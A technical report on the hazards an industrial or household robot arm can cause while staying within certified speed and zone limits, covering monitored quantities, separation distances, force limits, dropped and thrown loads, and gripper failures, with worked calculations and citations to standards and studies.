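# Hazards a robot can cause while staying within its certified speed and zone limits

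## What certified speed and zone limits check

Certified speed and zone limits are functions in a robot arm's controller that monitor how fast the arm moves and where it goes, and stop it when it crosses a bound that an engineer has set. They run separately from the program that directs the arm, so they apply whether that program is a routine someone wrote line by line or a neural network working from camera images. This makes them a natural safeguard for robots under neural-network control, whose next movement nobody can fully predict. How much protection they give depends on which quantities they measure. A robot can injure someone without moving too fast or leaving its permitted space, for example by letting go of a heavy part above a person's foot or carrying a blade slowly towards a hand.

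### Basic terms

ISO 12100, the general standard on risk assessment for machines, defines harm as physical injury or damage to health, a hazard as a potential source of harm, and risk as the combination of a harm's likelihood and severity. Under this definition, a smashed mug is not a harm unless it injures somebody. A metal casting hanging from a gripper two metres up is a hazard even if it never falls. The harm would be a broken foot, and the risk depends on how often the gripper fails, how often someone stands underneath and how heavy the casting is.

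The standards use "robot" to mean only the arm and its controller. The gripper or tool at the end of the arm is the end-effector, and whatever it holds is the load (manuals also say payload or workpiece). ISO's *Robotics* (2025), better known as ISO 10218-1, is the current international standard for industrial robots. It classes the robot as an incomplete machine and leaves the complete installation, called the robot application, to a companion standard. It also avoids the popular term "collaborative robot", on the grounds that only an application can be shown to be fit for work alongside people.

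A learned policy is a neural network that turns camera images, and often an instruction, into arm movements and gripper commands. Its behaviour comes from training, usually on recorded demonstrations, so engineers have no list of programmed positions to inspect beforehand. A vision-language-action model is a learned policy built on a model trained on images and text, so it can follow instructions such as "put the mug in the box".

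### The monitored quantities

Manufacturers sell broadly similar sets of limits under different names. The table compares two sets, one from ABB's *Functional safety and SafeMove* (2025), the manual for its safety option, and one from Universal Robots' *Configurable Safety Functions*. The "tool point" is a point an engineer defines on the end-effector, typically its tip.

| Quantity | ABB | Universal Robots |
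|---|---|---|
| Joint position | Allowed range for each axis | Upper and lower limit for each joint |
| Joint speed | Maximum and minimum for each axis | Upper limit |
| Tool speed | Tool point, elbow and chosen points on the tool | Elbow, tool flange and chosen tool positions |
| Zone | Up to 16 zones that the tool, and optionally the upper arm, must stay inside or outside | Planes that bound the tool, or the tool and elbow |
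| Tool orientation | Allowed direction with a tolerance | Allowed range of directions |
| Standstill | Stop if any supervised axis starts to move | Not in the list |
| Force | External force on the tool and torque on each joint, on some models | Force that the tool and elbow exert in clamping |
| Stopping | Deceleration during a controlled stop | Time and distance needed to stop |

Universal Robots adds limits on the arm's momentum and mechanical power. The term "motion limits", used in the rest of this report, simplifies what the table shows.

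The certified limits cover speed, position and zone, and on some robots also tool orientation. A separate method, power and force limiting, covers force and is described below.

Nearly all of these figures come from the arm itself. Sensors in the motors measure the joint angles, and the controller combines these with stored dimensions of the arm and tool to calculate the tool point's position and speed. FANUC America's *Controls Integration* advertises zone and speed checks that run on redundant processors with no external sensors. The calculation is accurate only if the stored dimensions are. ABB cautions that the tool in the safety configuration must match the tool in the running program, or the controller will supervise the wrong point.

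Crossing a limit normally triggers a protective stop, and ABB's manual describes two kinds. A category 0 stop cuts motor power immediately and applies the brakes, and the arm may leave its planned path as it slows. A category 1 stop keeps the motors powered so that the arm brakes along the path. ABB's robots start braking only after the arm has crossed the limit, so the engineer has to leave room beyond it. Universal Robots' controller accounts for the expected stopping distance in its position and orientation limits and slows the arm before it reaches them.

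### What "safety-rated" means

Unlike an ordinary software speed check, a safety-rated limit comes with evidence that it will keep working when components fail. ISO 13849 grades such functions by their probability of a dangerous failure per hour, from performance level a (the lowest) to e. ABB and Universal Robots both state level d, which means fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours (about 114 years) of continuous running. Both use a "category 3" design, in which no single fault may disable the function. ABB does this by using two parallel processors to compare the motor positions the main computer ordered with those the drives report.

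ABB notes that working under an unbalanced axis, which gravity would pull down if its brake failed, may require level e instead of level d. ABB's system does not provide level e. The 2025 standard accepts the lower level b for small, slow and weak "Class I" robots, according to *Robot safety*, a guide from the safety-fence maker Axelent.

A performance level describes how reliably the controller enforces a speed or zone limit. A controller rated at performance level d enforces a zone just as reliably when the zone is drawn in the wrong place. The people who install the robot use risk assessment and testing to determine whether each limit suits the job.

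### Speed and separation monitoring

A fixed speed limit takes no account of where people are. Speed and separation monitoring adds a laser scanner, camera or similar sensor that measures the distance to the nearest person, and the robot slows or stops when that distance falls below a calculated minimum, the protective separation distance. Bricher and Müller (2025), in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods...*, set out the formula:

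Sp = Sh + Sr + Ss + C + Zd + Zr

- Sh is the distance the person covers while the system reacts and the robot stops. Unless a sensor measures the person's speed, the calculation assumes 1.6 m/s at separations above 0.5 m and 2.0 m/s below that.
- Sr is the distance the robot covers during the reaction time, before it starts to brake.
- Ss is the distance it covers while braking.
- C is the intrusion distance: how far a body part can reach into the sensing field before the sensor registers it. For light-beam sensors C = 8(d − 14), where d is the sensor's detection capability in millimetres, roughly the smallest object it reliably detects.
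- Zd is the uncertainty in the person's measured position.
- Zr is the uncertainty in the robot's own position.

*LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance between a Human and a Robot* simplifies the formula by replacing the first three terms with speeds and times. Suppose the arm moves towards a person at 1.0 m/s, the sensor and controller take 0.1 s to react, and braking takes another 0.3 s at a steady deceleration. The person walks at 1.6 m/s for the whole 0.4 s, so Sh is 0.64 m. The robot travels 0.10 m before braking and 0.15 m during it, because its average speed while braking is half its initial speed. A sensor with d = 30 mm gives C = 8 × 16 = 128 mm. With 0.10 m of uncertainty about the person's position and 0.01 m about the robot's, the total is about 1.13 m.

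The person's walking accounts for more than half of that distance, so halving the robot's speed helps mainly by shortening the time it takes to stop. If the braking time also halves, the required distance falls to about 0.73 m. The assumed approach speed matters just as much. It is 1.6 m/s, a brisk walk, so someone running at the robot covers more ground than the formula allows for.

Slow sensing increases the required separation for the same reason. Bricher and Müller tested four deep-learning methods for locating people with a depth camera, and the delays added as much as 1.4 m, the distance a person walks in nearly 0.9 s. (They dropped the braking term Ss because their system slows the robot to a speed at which contact is tolerable instead of stopping it.) Their best method still cut the time for a screwdriving task by more than 15% compared with a conventional laser scanner. But they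 tested only one task with one person, the system has no safety certification, and the recognition failed to detect the person in some body poses.

### Power and force limiting

Some jobs require a person and a robot to work on the same workpiece, so they cannot stay a metre apart. Power and force limiting allows contact but keeps its force and pressure below thresholds for each part of the body. The thresholds come from ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification, most of which the 2025 robot standards have incorporated. Its definitions, reproduced by Certifico, distinguish clamped contact, where the body part is trapped between the robot and something else, from free contact, where the body part can recoil.

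DGUV, the umbrella body of Germany's statutory accident insurers, lists three safety functions that the method usually needs. The controller must monitor force or torque, speed (so that a stop takes effect before the force climbs too high), and position (so that different areas can have different limits). Pressure follows from the force and the shape of the surfaces that could touch someone, and the list does not include measuring it directly. Engineers have to know the shape of those surfaces in advance.

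In practice, the permitted speed is found by driving the robot into a measuring device. Bricher and Müller set a seven-jointed KUKA arm to stop when the external torque at any joint exceeded 20 newton-metres. They drove it into a force and pressure gauge ten times at each of five speeds, then used the readings to find the highest acceptable speed for each body part. Force determined the result when the arm moved towards the operator, but pressure also mattered when it moved vertically and could squeeze a body part. The results hold for that arm, tool and task. A different load in the gripper changes the mass and perhaps the contact surface, and sharp edges have the largest effect on pressure.

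For free contact, a rough calculation shows how mass and speed trade off. The energy available in a collision is E = ½μv², where v is the closing speed and μ = m₁m₂/(m₁ + m₂) combines the robot's effective mass (the mass it presents at the point and in the direction of impact) with the mass of the body part. Axelent lists energy limits of 0.49 J for the hand, 1.6 J for the chest and 0.11 J for the face. An arm with an effective mass of 10 kg stays within the limit up to about 1.3 m/s against a 0.6 kg hand, but only up to about 0.6 m/s against a 40 kg chest. The hand allows a higher speed, even though the chest tolerates over three times the energy, because the hand moves out of the way. This calculation does not cover clamping, since a trapped hand cannot move away.

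### The 250 mm/s reduced speed

The 250 mm/s limit in most robot manuals applies to manual mode and is not a general safe speed. In manual mode, someone stands near the arm to program or adjust it, often with the usual guards open. DGUV's *Industrial robots* pairs the limit with an enabling switch and hold-to-run control, so the arm moves only while the operator keeps the controls pressed. ABB's controller enforces the limit at the tool point, the wrist and the elbow. FANUC's *Safety functions for robots* describes the same limit for its manual mode.

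According to DGUV's guidance, there is generally only a bumping hazard at this speed. The energy calculation supports this for a light, blunt arm. With an effective mass of 10 kg, a collision with a 4.4 kg head at 250 mm/s involves about 0.10 J, just under Axelent's figure for the face. At 50 kg, it involves about 0.13 J, which is over that figure. DGUV measures the speed at the tool holder, but the tip of a long tool can move considerably faster than the holder when the wrist turns.

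A learned policy doing production work would normally run in automatic mode, where the 250 mm/s limit does not apply, though someone can configure a similar one. On ABB's robots, the configurable tool-speed limit is active in automatic mode but not in manual mode.

### One learned pick-and-place cycle

A vision-language-action model given the instruction "put the mug in the box" takes in a camera image several times a second and produces a small set of numbers each time. OpenVLA, an open model from 2024, produces seven: three for the change in the gripper's position, three for its rotation and one for opening or closing it. None of the seven identifies an object. The choice of the mug over the glass beside it shows only in where the arm goes, so the safety controller has no way to check it. If both objects are inside the permitted zone, reaching for either one is equally acceptable to the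 controller.

The limits check the motor positions derived from the six movement numbers. Software on an ordinary computer converts the numbers into a target position and passes it to the robot controller, which calculates the motor positions needed to get there. ABB's main computer sends those motor positions to the drives and the safety controller at the same time. The arm stops if it moves too fast, leaves the zone or tilts beyond the permitted angle, whether the motion came from the policy or a hand-written program.

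A robot controlled by a learned policy may stop more often than one running a conventional program. ABB supplies a planning aid that reads the safety configuration and slows the arm before it reaches a limit, but the aid is not a safety function and does not account for corrections that enter below the path planner. ABB warns that limit violations are more frequent with Externally Guided Motion, its interface for steering the arm from an outside computer, which is a natural way to connect a learned policy. The extra stops disrupt production but do not weaken the limits.

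Unlike the first six numbers, the seventh, the gripper command, typically becomes a digital signal or a message to the gripper. ABB's sample program closes the gripper with an ordinary program call. Universal Robots' *Safety Related Functions and Interfaces* states that the functioning of the end-effector "is not monitored". ABB's system can supervise the axes of an arm that carries a motor-driven welding gun, but not the axis that closes the gun.

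The load is a partial exception. On one ABB model, the CRB 15000, the controller can check after a pick whether the joint torques match the load declared in the program. An engineer enters up to eight loads and up to four zones where the load may change, and the arm makes a short test movement after each pick. The check compares masses, so a glass as heavy as the mug would pass. It also misses any change outside those zones, including a drop, and ABB tells users to design the application so that the robot cannot accidentally drop its load.

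While the arm carries the mug to the box, the limits on speed, zone and orientation apply again. The zone check covers the arm, the tool and any protective envelope an engineer has drawn around them. A load that sticks out of the envelope can cross a boundary while the tool stays inside it. At the box, the controller can confirm that the gripper is in a permitted place, but not that the box is underneath it. The command to release the mug is again an ordinary signal.

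A powered tool in place of the gripper works in much the same way. The command that starts a screwdriver, spray nozzle or laser normally bypasses the motion limits. ABB's supervision functions can switch a safety-rated output as well as stop the arm, so engineers can make the tool's power supply depend on that output. A laser would then fire only in a permitted zone and direction, but it could still fire with a hand in front of it.

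## Why limits on motion cannot tell some harmful acts from harmless ones

Dropped parts, bare blades and spilled drinks pose the same problem as the laser that can fire with a hand in front of it. More reliable speed and zone limits would not help, because the limits already work correctly in all these cases.

### The argument

1. A monitor can act only on its inputs. For motion limits the input is the arm's motion, x: its joint angles, positions, speeds and tool directions over time.
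2. Whether an act harms anyone depends on x and also on the state of the world, w. That includes the load, the tool, the objects nearby, and where people are and what they are doing.
3. Some pairs of situations have the same x but a different w, and only one of the two is harmful.

The monitor must therefore respond to both situations in the same way. Stopping the arm would also end a harmless and useful task, while letting it continue would allow the harmful act.

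Premise 1 is hard to dispute. *On Prediction-Based Properties of Discrete-Event Systems* (2025), a paper on the theory of controllers with incomplete information, includes it in its definition of such a controller. Adding a force sensor or a laser scanner adds entries to x, but the premise still applies to the longer list. Premise 2 agrees with ISO 10218-2, *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), the companion standard for complete installations. Its new edition emphasizes the robot application because that term includes the workpieces and the task program. The argument depends mostly on Premise 3, which needs examples.

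### Bolts, cups and blades

To explain why similar applications can carry different levels of risk, ISO 10218-2 contrasts a "small harmful payload like a hot metal bolt" with a large harmless one, a box of paper tissues.

Suppose the bolt weighs 200 g, about as much as the box of tissues, and an arm carries each along the same path to a worker's open hand at 0.5 m/s. The joint angles and speeds are the same in both cases, and the motor torques are nearly the same. The gripper opens wider for the box, but the motion limits do not cover the gripper. With an effective mass of 10 kg, the arm has 1.25 J of kinetic energy in both cases. But a steel bolt at 300 °C releases about 25,000 J of heat as it cools to 40 °C (0.2 kg × 490 J/kg per degree × 260 degrees). The worker would let go long before it cooled that far, but a small fraction of that heat is enough to cause a burn.

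Suppose a robot arm presses a knife in a plastic sheath against a person's forearm with a force of 20 N, then follows the same path and applies the same force with the knife unsheathed. If the sheath touches the skin over 200 mm², the pressure is 0.1 N/mm². A bare edge 20 mm long and 0.02 mm wide has an area of only 0.4 mm², so the pressure is 50 N/mm², or 500 times as high.

If a robot tilts a cup over someone's lap, the same motion scalds the person when the cup is full of hot coffee and does nothing when it is empty. A controller that measures load could detect the difference, because the coffee adds perhaps 250 g. If the second cup instead holds the same weight of cold water, the motion and the load both match, but only the coffee scalds.

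In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) used a robot arm to tilt an opaque bottle that was either full of rice or empty. A neural network predicted from camera images whether the next few movements would cause a spill, and a safety filter could then block them. At first the network badly underestimated the risk, putting the chance of a spill below 20% for more than half of the movement sequences that did spill rice. The researchers then lowered the filter's threshold so that it would miss only about 12% of spills. In 50 trials with each bottle, the filter blocked 86% of the pours from the full bottle and 82% of the harmless pours from the empty one.

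So the same filter went from allowing many spills to stopping nearly everything, and no threshold could have separated the two bottles well. Adding a touch sensor to the gripper's finger left the figure for the full bottle at 86% and cut needless stops to 40%. Spilled rice injures nobody, but the result is directly relevant to premise 3, since this filter had camera images and a motion monitor has much less information.

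### An exact version

The argument has a precise form in supervisory control theory, which studies controllers that permit or block events. *Relative Observability of Discrete-Event Systems and its Supremal Sublanguages* (Cai, Zhang and Wonham, 2013) describes a system by the strings of events it can produce. Some events are invisible to the controller, and two strings look alike if they match once those events are deleted. Let K be the set of strings that a safety rule permits. A controller can enforce exactly K only if K is "observable", meaning that whenever two permitted strings look alike and the same next event is possible after both, the rule permits that event after both or after neither.

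In the ISO example, the robot picks up either the tissues or the bolt, then carries it to the worker. A sensible rule would allow the robot to carry the tissues but not the bolt. The controller cannot observe which object the robot picked up, so the two sequences of events look the same to it. The rule K is therefore not observable, and no controller can enforce it.

Two stricter rules are enforceable. One forbids picking up the bolt, and the other permits picking up either object but forbids carrying both. Neither permits everything the other does, and a rule that permits whatever either of them permits is K again. In general, as Cai and colleagues explain, an unenforceable rule has no single least restrictive substitute under this definition, so someone has to choose which useful behaviour to give up.

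### Stopping, allowing or slowing

If a motion monitor cannot tell a harmful movement from a harmless one, it must stop both to prevent the harm, and the rarer the harmful movements are, the more harmless ones it stops for each harmful one. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What “Safe Robot” Means*, calculate that a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and acts as intended 99% of the time makes 100 mistakes a day. If all 100 stay within the limits and look like the other 9,900 movements, the monitor can prevent them only by stopping all 10,000.

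Stopping can also be unsafe. In a second experiment by Kim and colleagues, the arm held a pan of wax motionless on a hotplate, and the safe action was to lift it before the wax passed 72 °C. The camera-only filter failed to lift the pan in 17 of 20 trials. With an infrared camera added, it lifted the pan every time. An arm at rest satisfies every speed and zone limit, and a protective stop would have kept the pan on the heat.

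Besides stopping the arm or allowing the motion, a third option is to slow the arm in both situations. This works for some blades. *Towards Safe Robot Use with Edged or Pointed Objects* (2024) concludes from drop tests on pig and chicken tissue that a hand could avoid open wounds at contact speeds below about 0.5 m/s, or somewhat higher with a light arm and load. An engineer could then limit the arm to that speed whether the knife is bare or sheathed.

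Limits set for the worst case also slow every harmless movement, and two studies indicate by how much they can do so. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) compared a controller that used a fixed mass and always assumed a clamped face with one that had the arm's actual effective mass and information that any contact would be unclamped and with a less sensitive region, such as the torso. The second controller could move the arm more than ten times as fast. *Towards Unconstrained Collision Injury Protection Data Sets* (2024) estimates that knowing whether the robot would hit a finger or the rest of the hand could in theory allow up to eight times the speed, if marks on the skin are acceptable.

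Slowing the arm does little to reduce the risk of a burn from the hot bolt, though, and a part that falls one metre lands at 4.4 m/s no matter how slowly the arm was carrying it.

### Four ways past the limits

The harmful members of these pairs escape the limits by different routes, and the route largely decides which countermeasure can work.

Some harmful acts release energy that is not in the arm's motion. William Haddon, a physician who led the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, argued in the 1970s that injuries occur when energy reaches the body in amounts or at rates it cannot withstand. Runyan and Baker, in *Preventing injuries by understanding energy damage*, list the forms of energy he had in mind as kinetic, thermal, chemical, electrical and ionizing radiation. A speed limit caps the kinetic energy of the arm and its load while they move together. It does not limit the height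 of a casting above the floor, the heat in a bolt, the pressure in an air hose or the charge in a battery.

Other hazards depend on properties of the contact that the controller does not measure. According to Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, the severity of a contact depends on its geometry, the body region exposed and the person's ability to recoil. They define a safety margin for force as 1 − F/Fmax, where F is the total contact force and Fmax the highest acceptable one. If Fmax is 100 N, a sheathed knife and a bare one that each press with 20 N have the same margin, 0.8, because the total force does not reflect how the force is spread over the skin. The same formula works for pressure, but someone must then measure or predict the pressure. They call for additional criteria for sharp or tool-mediated contact, clamping,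 heat, electricity and chemicals.

A robot can also injure someone later, through an object it has moved. Suppose an arm sets a knife down with the blade over the edge of a worktop, and somebody brushes against it an hour later. The same movement would have been harmless on a worktop ten centimetres longer. The robot may be switched off by the time of the injury, so limiting its motion at that moment could not prevent it.

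Spills can cause harm in the same delayed way, depending on the load and what is beneath it. *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (Brunke, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an arm that may carry a dry sponge over a laptop but not a cup of water. *Foundation-Model-Guided Topology-Aware Semantic Risk Fields for Manipulation* (Lee, Guo and Kavraki, 2026) keeps the cup but adds a shelf above the laptop that would catch most of a spill. Water spilled on an extension lead, unlike water on a laptop, could injure someone who later picks up the lead.

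A person's own reaction can cause the injury. Pagliarani and colleagues note that close, rapid approaches can trigger an involuntary startle. An arm that approaches and stops half a metre away is harmless to someone watching it, but someone who turns round with a pan of hot oil and finds it there may spill the oil, even though the robot has touched nothing and kept its distance.

One accident can combine several of these, as when a startled person knocks over a hot load.

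### Three objections

Besides limiting motion, installers can monitor more quantities, choose safer loads and tools, or keep people out. Each measure removes some of the pairs. In the table, "gone" means that the harmful act in the pair can no longer occur.

| Same arm motion, different outcome | More monitoring | Safer loads and tools | Nobody within reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot bolt / box of tissues | A temperature sensor separates them | Gone if nothing hot is available | Gone until someone handles the bolt |
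| Full cup / empty cup | A load measurement separates them | Gone with a sealed lid | Gone, apart from a puddle left behind |
| Hot coffee / cold water | A temperature sensor separates them | Gone with a sealed lid | Gone until someone handles the cup |
| Bare blade / sheathed blade | Remains with force, weight and orientation sensing | Gone with blunt tools | Gone until someone handles the blade |
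| Slipping grip / firm grip | A slip sensor separates them | Remains, with less severe results for light loads | Gone unless the load flies out |
| Knife over the edge / knife on the worktop | Remains | Gone if there are no knives | Remains if someone enters later |
| Approach to an unaware person / to a watchful one | Remains | Remains | Gone |

#### Monitoring more quantities

Adding a sensor helps distinguish a harmful act from a harmless one only if the two differ in what the sensor measures. An orientation limit, for instance, distinguishes an upright cup from a tilted one but not a full cup from an empty one, and a limit strict enough to prevent spills also prevents pouring. Force sensing detects contact only after it has begun, which may be too late to prevent a cut from a sharp edge.

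Grip sensing is improving quickly. Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, describes the hands of NEO, a home robot from the company 1X, which have touch sensing and force control. 爱范儿's *这个机器人的手，有点灵活过头了* (2026), a Chinese article on the same hand, adds that it measures pressure, contact position, sideways force and the tendency to slip. If a grape starts to slide, the robot can turn its fingers under it instead of squeezing harder. Such sensing could prevent many drops, but it gives no warning that a securely held object is hot or sharp. A slip signal would also need the same evidence of reliability as any other safety function before anyone could rely on it as one.

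Better software only partly makes up for the missing sensor. Kim and colleagues measured how much each camera revealed about whether the wax was overheating, on a scale from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything). The ordinary camera scored 0.22 and the infrared camera 0.80. They then trained a network to predict infrared images from ordinary ones, so that the robot could work without the infrared camera. This version lifted the pan in all 20 trials, which was an improvement, but it scored only 0.15. It had learned that lifting helps but could not judge well when lifting was necessary, and it lifted the pan earlier and at more variable temperatures than the version with the infrared camera.

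An engineer also has to know which quantity to measure. In a factory cell with one product, the risk assessment usually makes this clear. But a robot that picks up whatever a household contains may encounter hazards that nobody thought to fit a sensor for.

#### Restricting the loads and tools

If the harmful member of a pair never occurs, the monitor can safely allow the motion every time. This corresponds to the first of Haddon's countermeasures, which is to avoid creating the dangerous energy. This approach suits factories well. A cell that handles only boxes of tissues has no hot bolts. According to ANSI's summary of the standard, ISO 10218-1 leaves hazards such as welding and laser cutting to the design of the application. An engineer can also confine a hazard to one place. If hot bolts pass through only one corner of the cell, a strict limit on motion in that corner also limits what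 the robot can do with them.

Home robots can use the same approach. The chief executive of 1X says that NEO cannot pick up very heavy, hot or sharp things, according to Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores*.

The reliability of a restriction on what a robot may carry depends on how it is enforced. Weak motors limit the weight a robot can lift, but a ban on hot or sharp objects needs some other enforcement, because a gripper that can hold a wooden spoon can usually hold a knife. If a learned policy enforces the ban, the ban is only as reliable as the policy's recognition of knives, and motion limits cannot check that recognition. Locking the knives away avoids this problem, but normally harmless objects can still become dangerous in the wrong place, such as a tea towel on a lit hob.

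#### Keeping people out

Keeping people away from the robot is the most effective of the three measures while it lasts, because a dropped casting or a bare blade cannot injure someone who is not there. It also does not require anyone to foresee which object will be dangerous. Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* lists fences, safety scanners, light curtains and the robot's own safety functions as ways to do this. Hazards remain when an object or a person crosses the boundary. A load may fly over a fence, a badly fastened part may leave the cell with the finished product, or a worker who enters after a stop may find a bolt still hot.

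The larger difficulty is that many planned robots have to work among people. Pagliarani and colleagues warn that systems designed only to avoid contact may halt or withdraw so often that people cannot work with them. In the care home that Rachman and colleagues imagine, robots hand cups of coffee to elderly residents, so no zone can keep the residents away from the cups they asked for. ISO limits the 10218 standards to workplaces with working adults, and excludes household products and places open to the public.

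Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, expects humanoid robots to begin working without fences within 18 months. He cites Erikk Cass of the data company iMerit, who says that in a home they would encounter children, pets, clutter, people who move unpredictably, changing light and half-hidden objects. Under those conditions, an installer cannot list the loads in advance or keep everyone out of reach.

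## Dropped and thrown loads

A falling load can gain far more energy from gravity than from the arm that carried it. A 5 kg casting carried at 0.25 m/s, the reduced speed of manual mode, has ½ × 5 × 0.25² = 0.16 J of kinetic energy. If the gripper releases it 1.5 m above the floor, gravity adds 5 × 9.81 × 1.5 = 74 J, and the casting lands at 5.4 m/s. Lowering the speed limit, even to zero, would remove only the 0.16 J. The arm can cause the same fall by nudging the casting off a shelf.

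The arm's speed matters much more for how far the load travels sideways before it lands.

### How far a released load can travel

Let v be the load's speed at release, h its height above the floor and g the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s². Without gravity, the load would travel a distance vt along a straight line in time t. Gravity pulls it ½gt² below that line. If it lands at a horizontal distance x, the straight line has a horizontal side of x and a vertical side of ½gt² − h, so by Pythagoras:

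x² = (vt)² − (½gt² − h)²

The right-hand side is greatest when t² = 2h/g + 2v²/g². Putting that value back gives the greatest distance the load can fly, whatever direction it was moving in:

x = (v/g) × √(v² + 2gh)

The table applies this to a 5 kg load released 1.5 m above the floor.

| Speed at release | Greatest flight distance | Greatest rise above release point | Energy on reaching the floor |
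|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 m/s | 0.14 m | 3 mm | 74 J |
| 1 m/s | 0.56 m | 5 cm | 76 J |
| 2 m/s | 1.2 m | 20 cm | 84 J |
| 10 m/s | 11.6 m | 5.1 m | 324 J |

As the robot's speed rises from 0.25 to 2 m/s, the distance a released load travels grows more than eightfold, while its energy at impact rises by only 14%. A speed limit therefore restricts how far a load can be thrown but barely reduces the impact energy of a dropped one.

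A zone limit bounds the tool, so a load can land outside the zone even if the tool stays inside it. If the arm may reach the edge of its zone at 2 m/s and people stand just beyond that edge, a load released there can land among them, 1.2 m past the edge. The area people keep out of must extend at least that far past the tool's zone, plus the length of load that sticks out beyond the tool and the distance the arm overshoots while stopping. The throw distance depends on the speed of the load, which can exceed that of the tool point. A wrist turning at 180° per second moves the far end of a half-metre bar at 1.6 m/s even when the rest of the arm is still.

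The formula covers only the flight to the first landing. A load that bounces up at half its downward speed stays in the air for another 0.55 s, as long as the original fall, and travels up to 1.1 m farther at a horizontal speed of 2 m/s. Rolling can carry it farther still. A solid steel cylinder rolling at 1 m/s against a resistance of 2% of its weight travels nearly 4 m, while a box sliding at the same speed on a floor with a friction coefficient of 0.4 stops within 13 cm. A fence may not stop the cylinder, because DGUV allows a gap of up to 180 mm under a guard. Round parts need a raised lip around the cell or a barrier that reaches the floor.

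### Injury thresholds for falling objects

Shipping and offshore oil companies grade falling objects by their energy. The ship insurer Britannia P&I's *Preventing Serious Injuries from Dropped Objects in the Maritime Industry* (2024) gives about 40 J as the energy at which a blunt object would probably cause serious injury. In its example, a container twistlock, a steel fitting of about 5 kg, could cause a major injury if dropped 2 m (98 J), and a death becomes significantly more likely at 3 m (147 J).

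SfS's *Notat om fallenergi* (2019), a note from a Norwegian offshore safety body, uses finer bands:

| Energy | Expected result |
|---|---|
| 0–20 J | No injury, or first aid |
| 20–40 J | Medical treatment |
| 40–80 J | Injury with time off work |
| 80–120 J | Serious injury |
| Over 120 J | Possible death |

The casting in the example is near the top of the time-off-work band if the arm is moving slowly and just inside the serious-injury band if it is moving at 2 m/s.

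These bands are rough. SfS used to mark everything above 40 J as possibly fatal, but changed this because it knew of no deaths at such a low energy. It cites a person who survived being hit on the head by a 12 kg scaffold plank that had fallen 3.5 m (over 400 J, though a pipe slowed the plank a little). The 120 J figure is a midpoint between the limits that DROPS, an oil and gas industry group, uses for light and heavy objects. SfS found little research on injuries between 40 and 120 J, so it split that range in half.

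The bands also assume that the person is wearing a helmet. According to Axess Digital's *Information Document*, the DROPS calculator also assumes safety boots, eye protection and a blunt object. A resident in slippers has none of that protection, so the same energy would probably injure them more severely than the bands suggest. Feet are especially exposed. RecallCheck, which republishes injury reports made to the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), describes a worker who dropped a metal plate of about 46 by 48 cm on his foot while carrying it by hand in July 2025. He went to hospital with a fracture.

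The limits for contact with a moving arm are far lower, at 0.49 J for a hand, but they mark the contact a person can tolerate rather than the onset of serious injury. The casting's 74 J is therefore not 150 times the dangerous level, although it is about 150 times the hand limit.

### How a gripper loses its load

*Robotics — Safety design for industrial robot systems* (ISO/TR 20218-1, 2018), ISO's guidance on end-effectors, lists limits that an engineer should consider for a gripper, including load weight, grasping force, suction or magnetic pull, friction between the fingers and the load, and maximum speed and acceleration. A load can come loose if any of these is wrong.

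Two flat fingers hold a load by friction. Each finger presses with a force N and resists sliding with at most μN, where μ is the coefficient of friction. Together they have to support the load's weight and supply any upward acceleration a:

2μN ≥ m(g + a), so N ≥ m(g + a) / 2μ

With a friction coefficient of 0.3, each finger of a two-finger gripper must press with 2 × 9.81 / (2 × 0.3) = 33 N to hold a 2 kg load at rest. If a film of oil lowers the coefficient to 0.1, each finger must press with 98 N.

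The formula assumes that the fingers hold the load at its centre of mass. If they grip a 2 kg bar 10 cm to one side, its weight exerts a turning moment of 2 N·m. Round finger pads 20 mm across would have to press with about 490 N each to resist that moment by friction alone. In an ordinary gripper, the bar would pivot until it hung down, and might then slide out or hit something.

A vacuum cup holds with a force equal to its area times the pressure difference. A 40 mm cup at 60 kPa below atmospheric pressure pulls with 75 N, enough to support a 5 kg box weighing 49 N. The pull weakens if air leaks in through porous cardboard or a torn lip, and it disappears soon after the pump fails unless something seals the line. In its vacuum gripper manual, Robotiq lists dropping and ejecting the load among the risks of losing vacuum. An electric or pneumatic gripper without a spring or lock can also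 lose its grip when its supply fails.

Incorrect settings can cause a drop even if no component fails. According to its manual, users of Robotiq's finger gripper should set the pinch force and speed for the application, and a force chosen for a light part will not hold a heavy one. On arms that estimate outside forces from the motor torques, a load heavier than the declared payload can look like a collision and trigger a protective stop. Universal Robots' *Liability and Intended Use* requires the installer's risk assessment to cover the payload and speed of both the workpiece and the robot.

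A tool changer, the coupling that lets an arm swap end-effectors, can also fail by unlocking, which drops the gripper and the load together. ISO/TR 20218-1 notes that an unusual exchange time can indicate a fault in the changer or the robot.

*Stow* (2025) analysed 100,000 attempts by a robot to pack items into fabric shelves in a large e-commerce warehouse. The robot used neural networks to interpret camera images, but engineers had designed its movements. In 3,767 attempts, an item fell to the floor, either from the gripper or from the shelf. The robot stowed an average of 224 items an hour, so roughly ten items fell each hour.

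About a fifth of the falls involved the elastic bands that hold items in the shelf compartments. When the robot failed to pull a band fully aside, the band could catch the item and throw it back out with energy that did not come from the arm. In other cases, a thin or soft item slid down the front of the shelf without producing a force the robot could interpret. Falls to the floor were the leading cause of damaged goods.

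### When a protective stop causes the drop

A protective stop can pull a load out of a gripper that was holding it securely. If the arm is lowering the 2 kg load at 2 m/s and stops in 0.1 s, it decelerates at 20 m/s², and each finger must press with 2 × (9.81 + 20) / 0.6 = 99 N, three times the force needed at rest. Stopping a horizontal movement along the finger faces just as quickly takes 74 N per finger. Stopping an upward movement takes 34 N, and the load tends to slide up out of the fingers.

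If the fingers press with 60 N, nearly double the force needed at rest, friction can slow the load's descent at only 8.2 m/s². The arm stops in 10 cm, but the load needs 24 cm. It slides 14 cm through the fingers, more than the length of many fingers, and then falls.

A speed limit does make this kind of drop less likely. At 0.25 m/s, with the same deceleration and grip, the load slides only about 2 mm. The slip distance varies with the square of the speed, so even a modest reduction helps.

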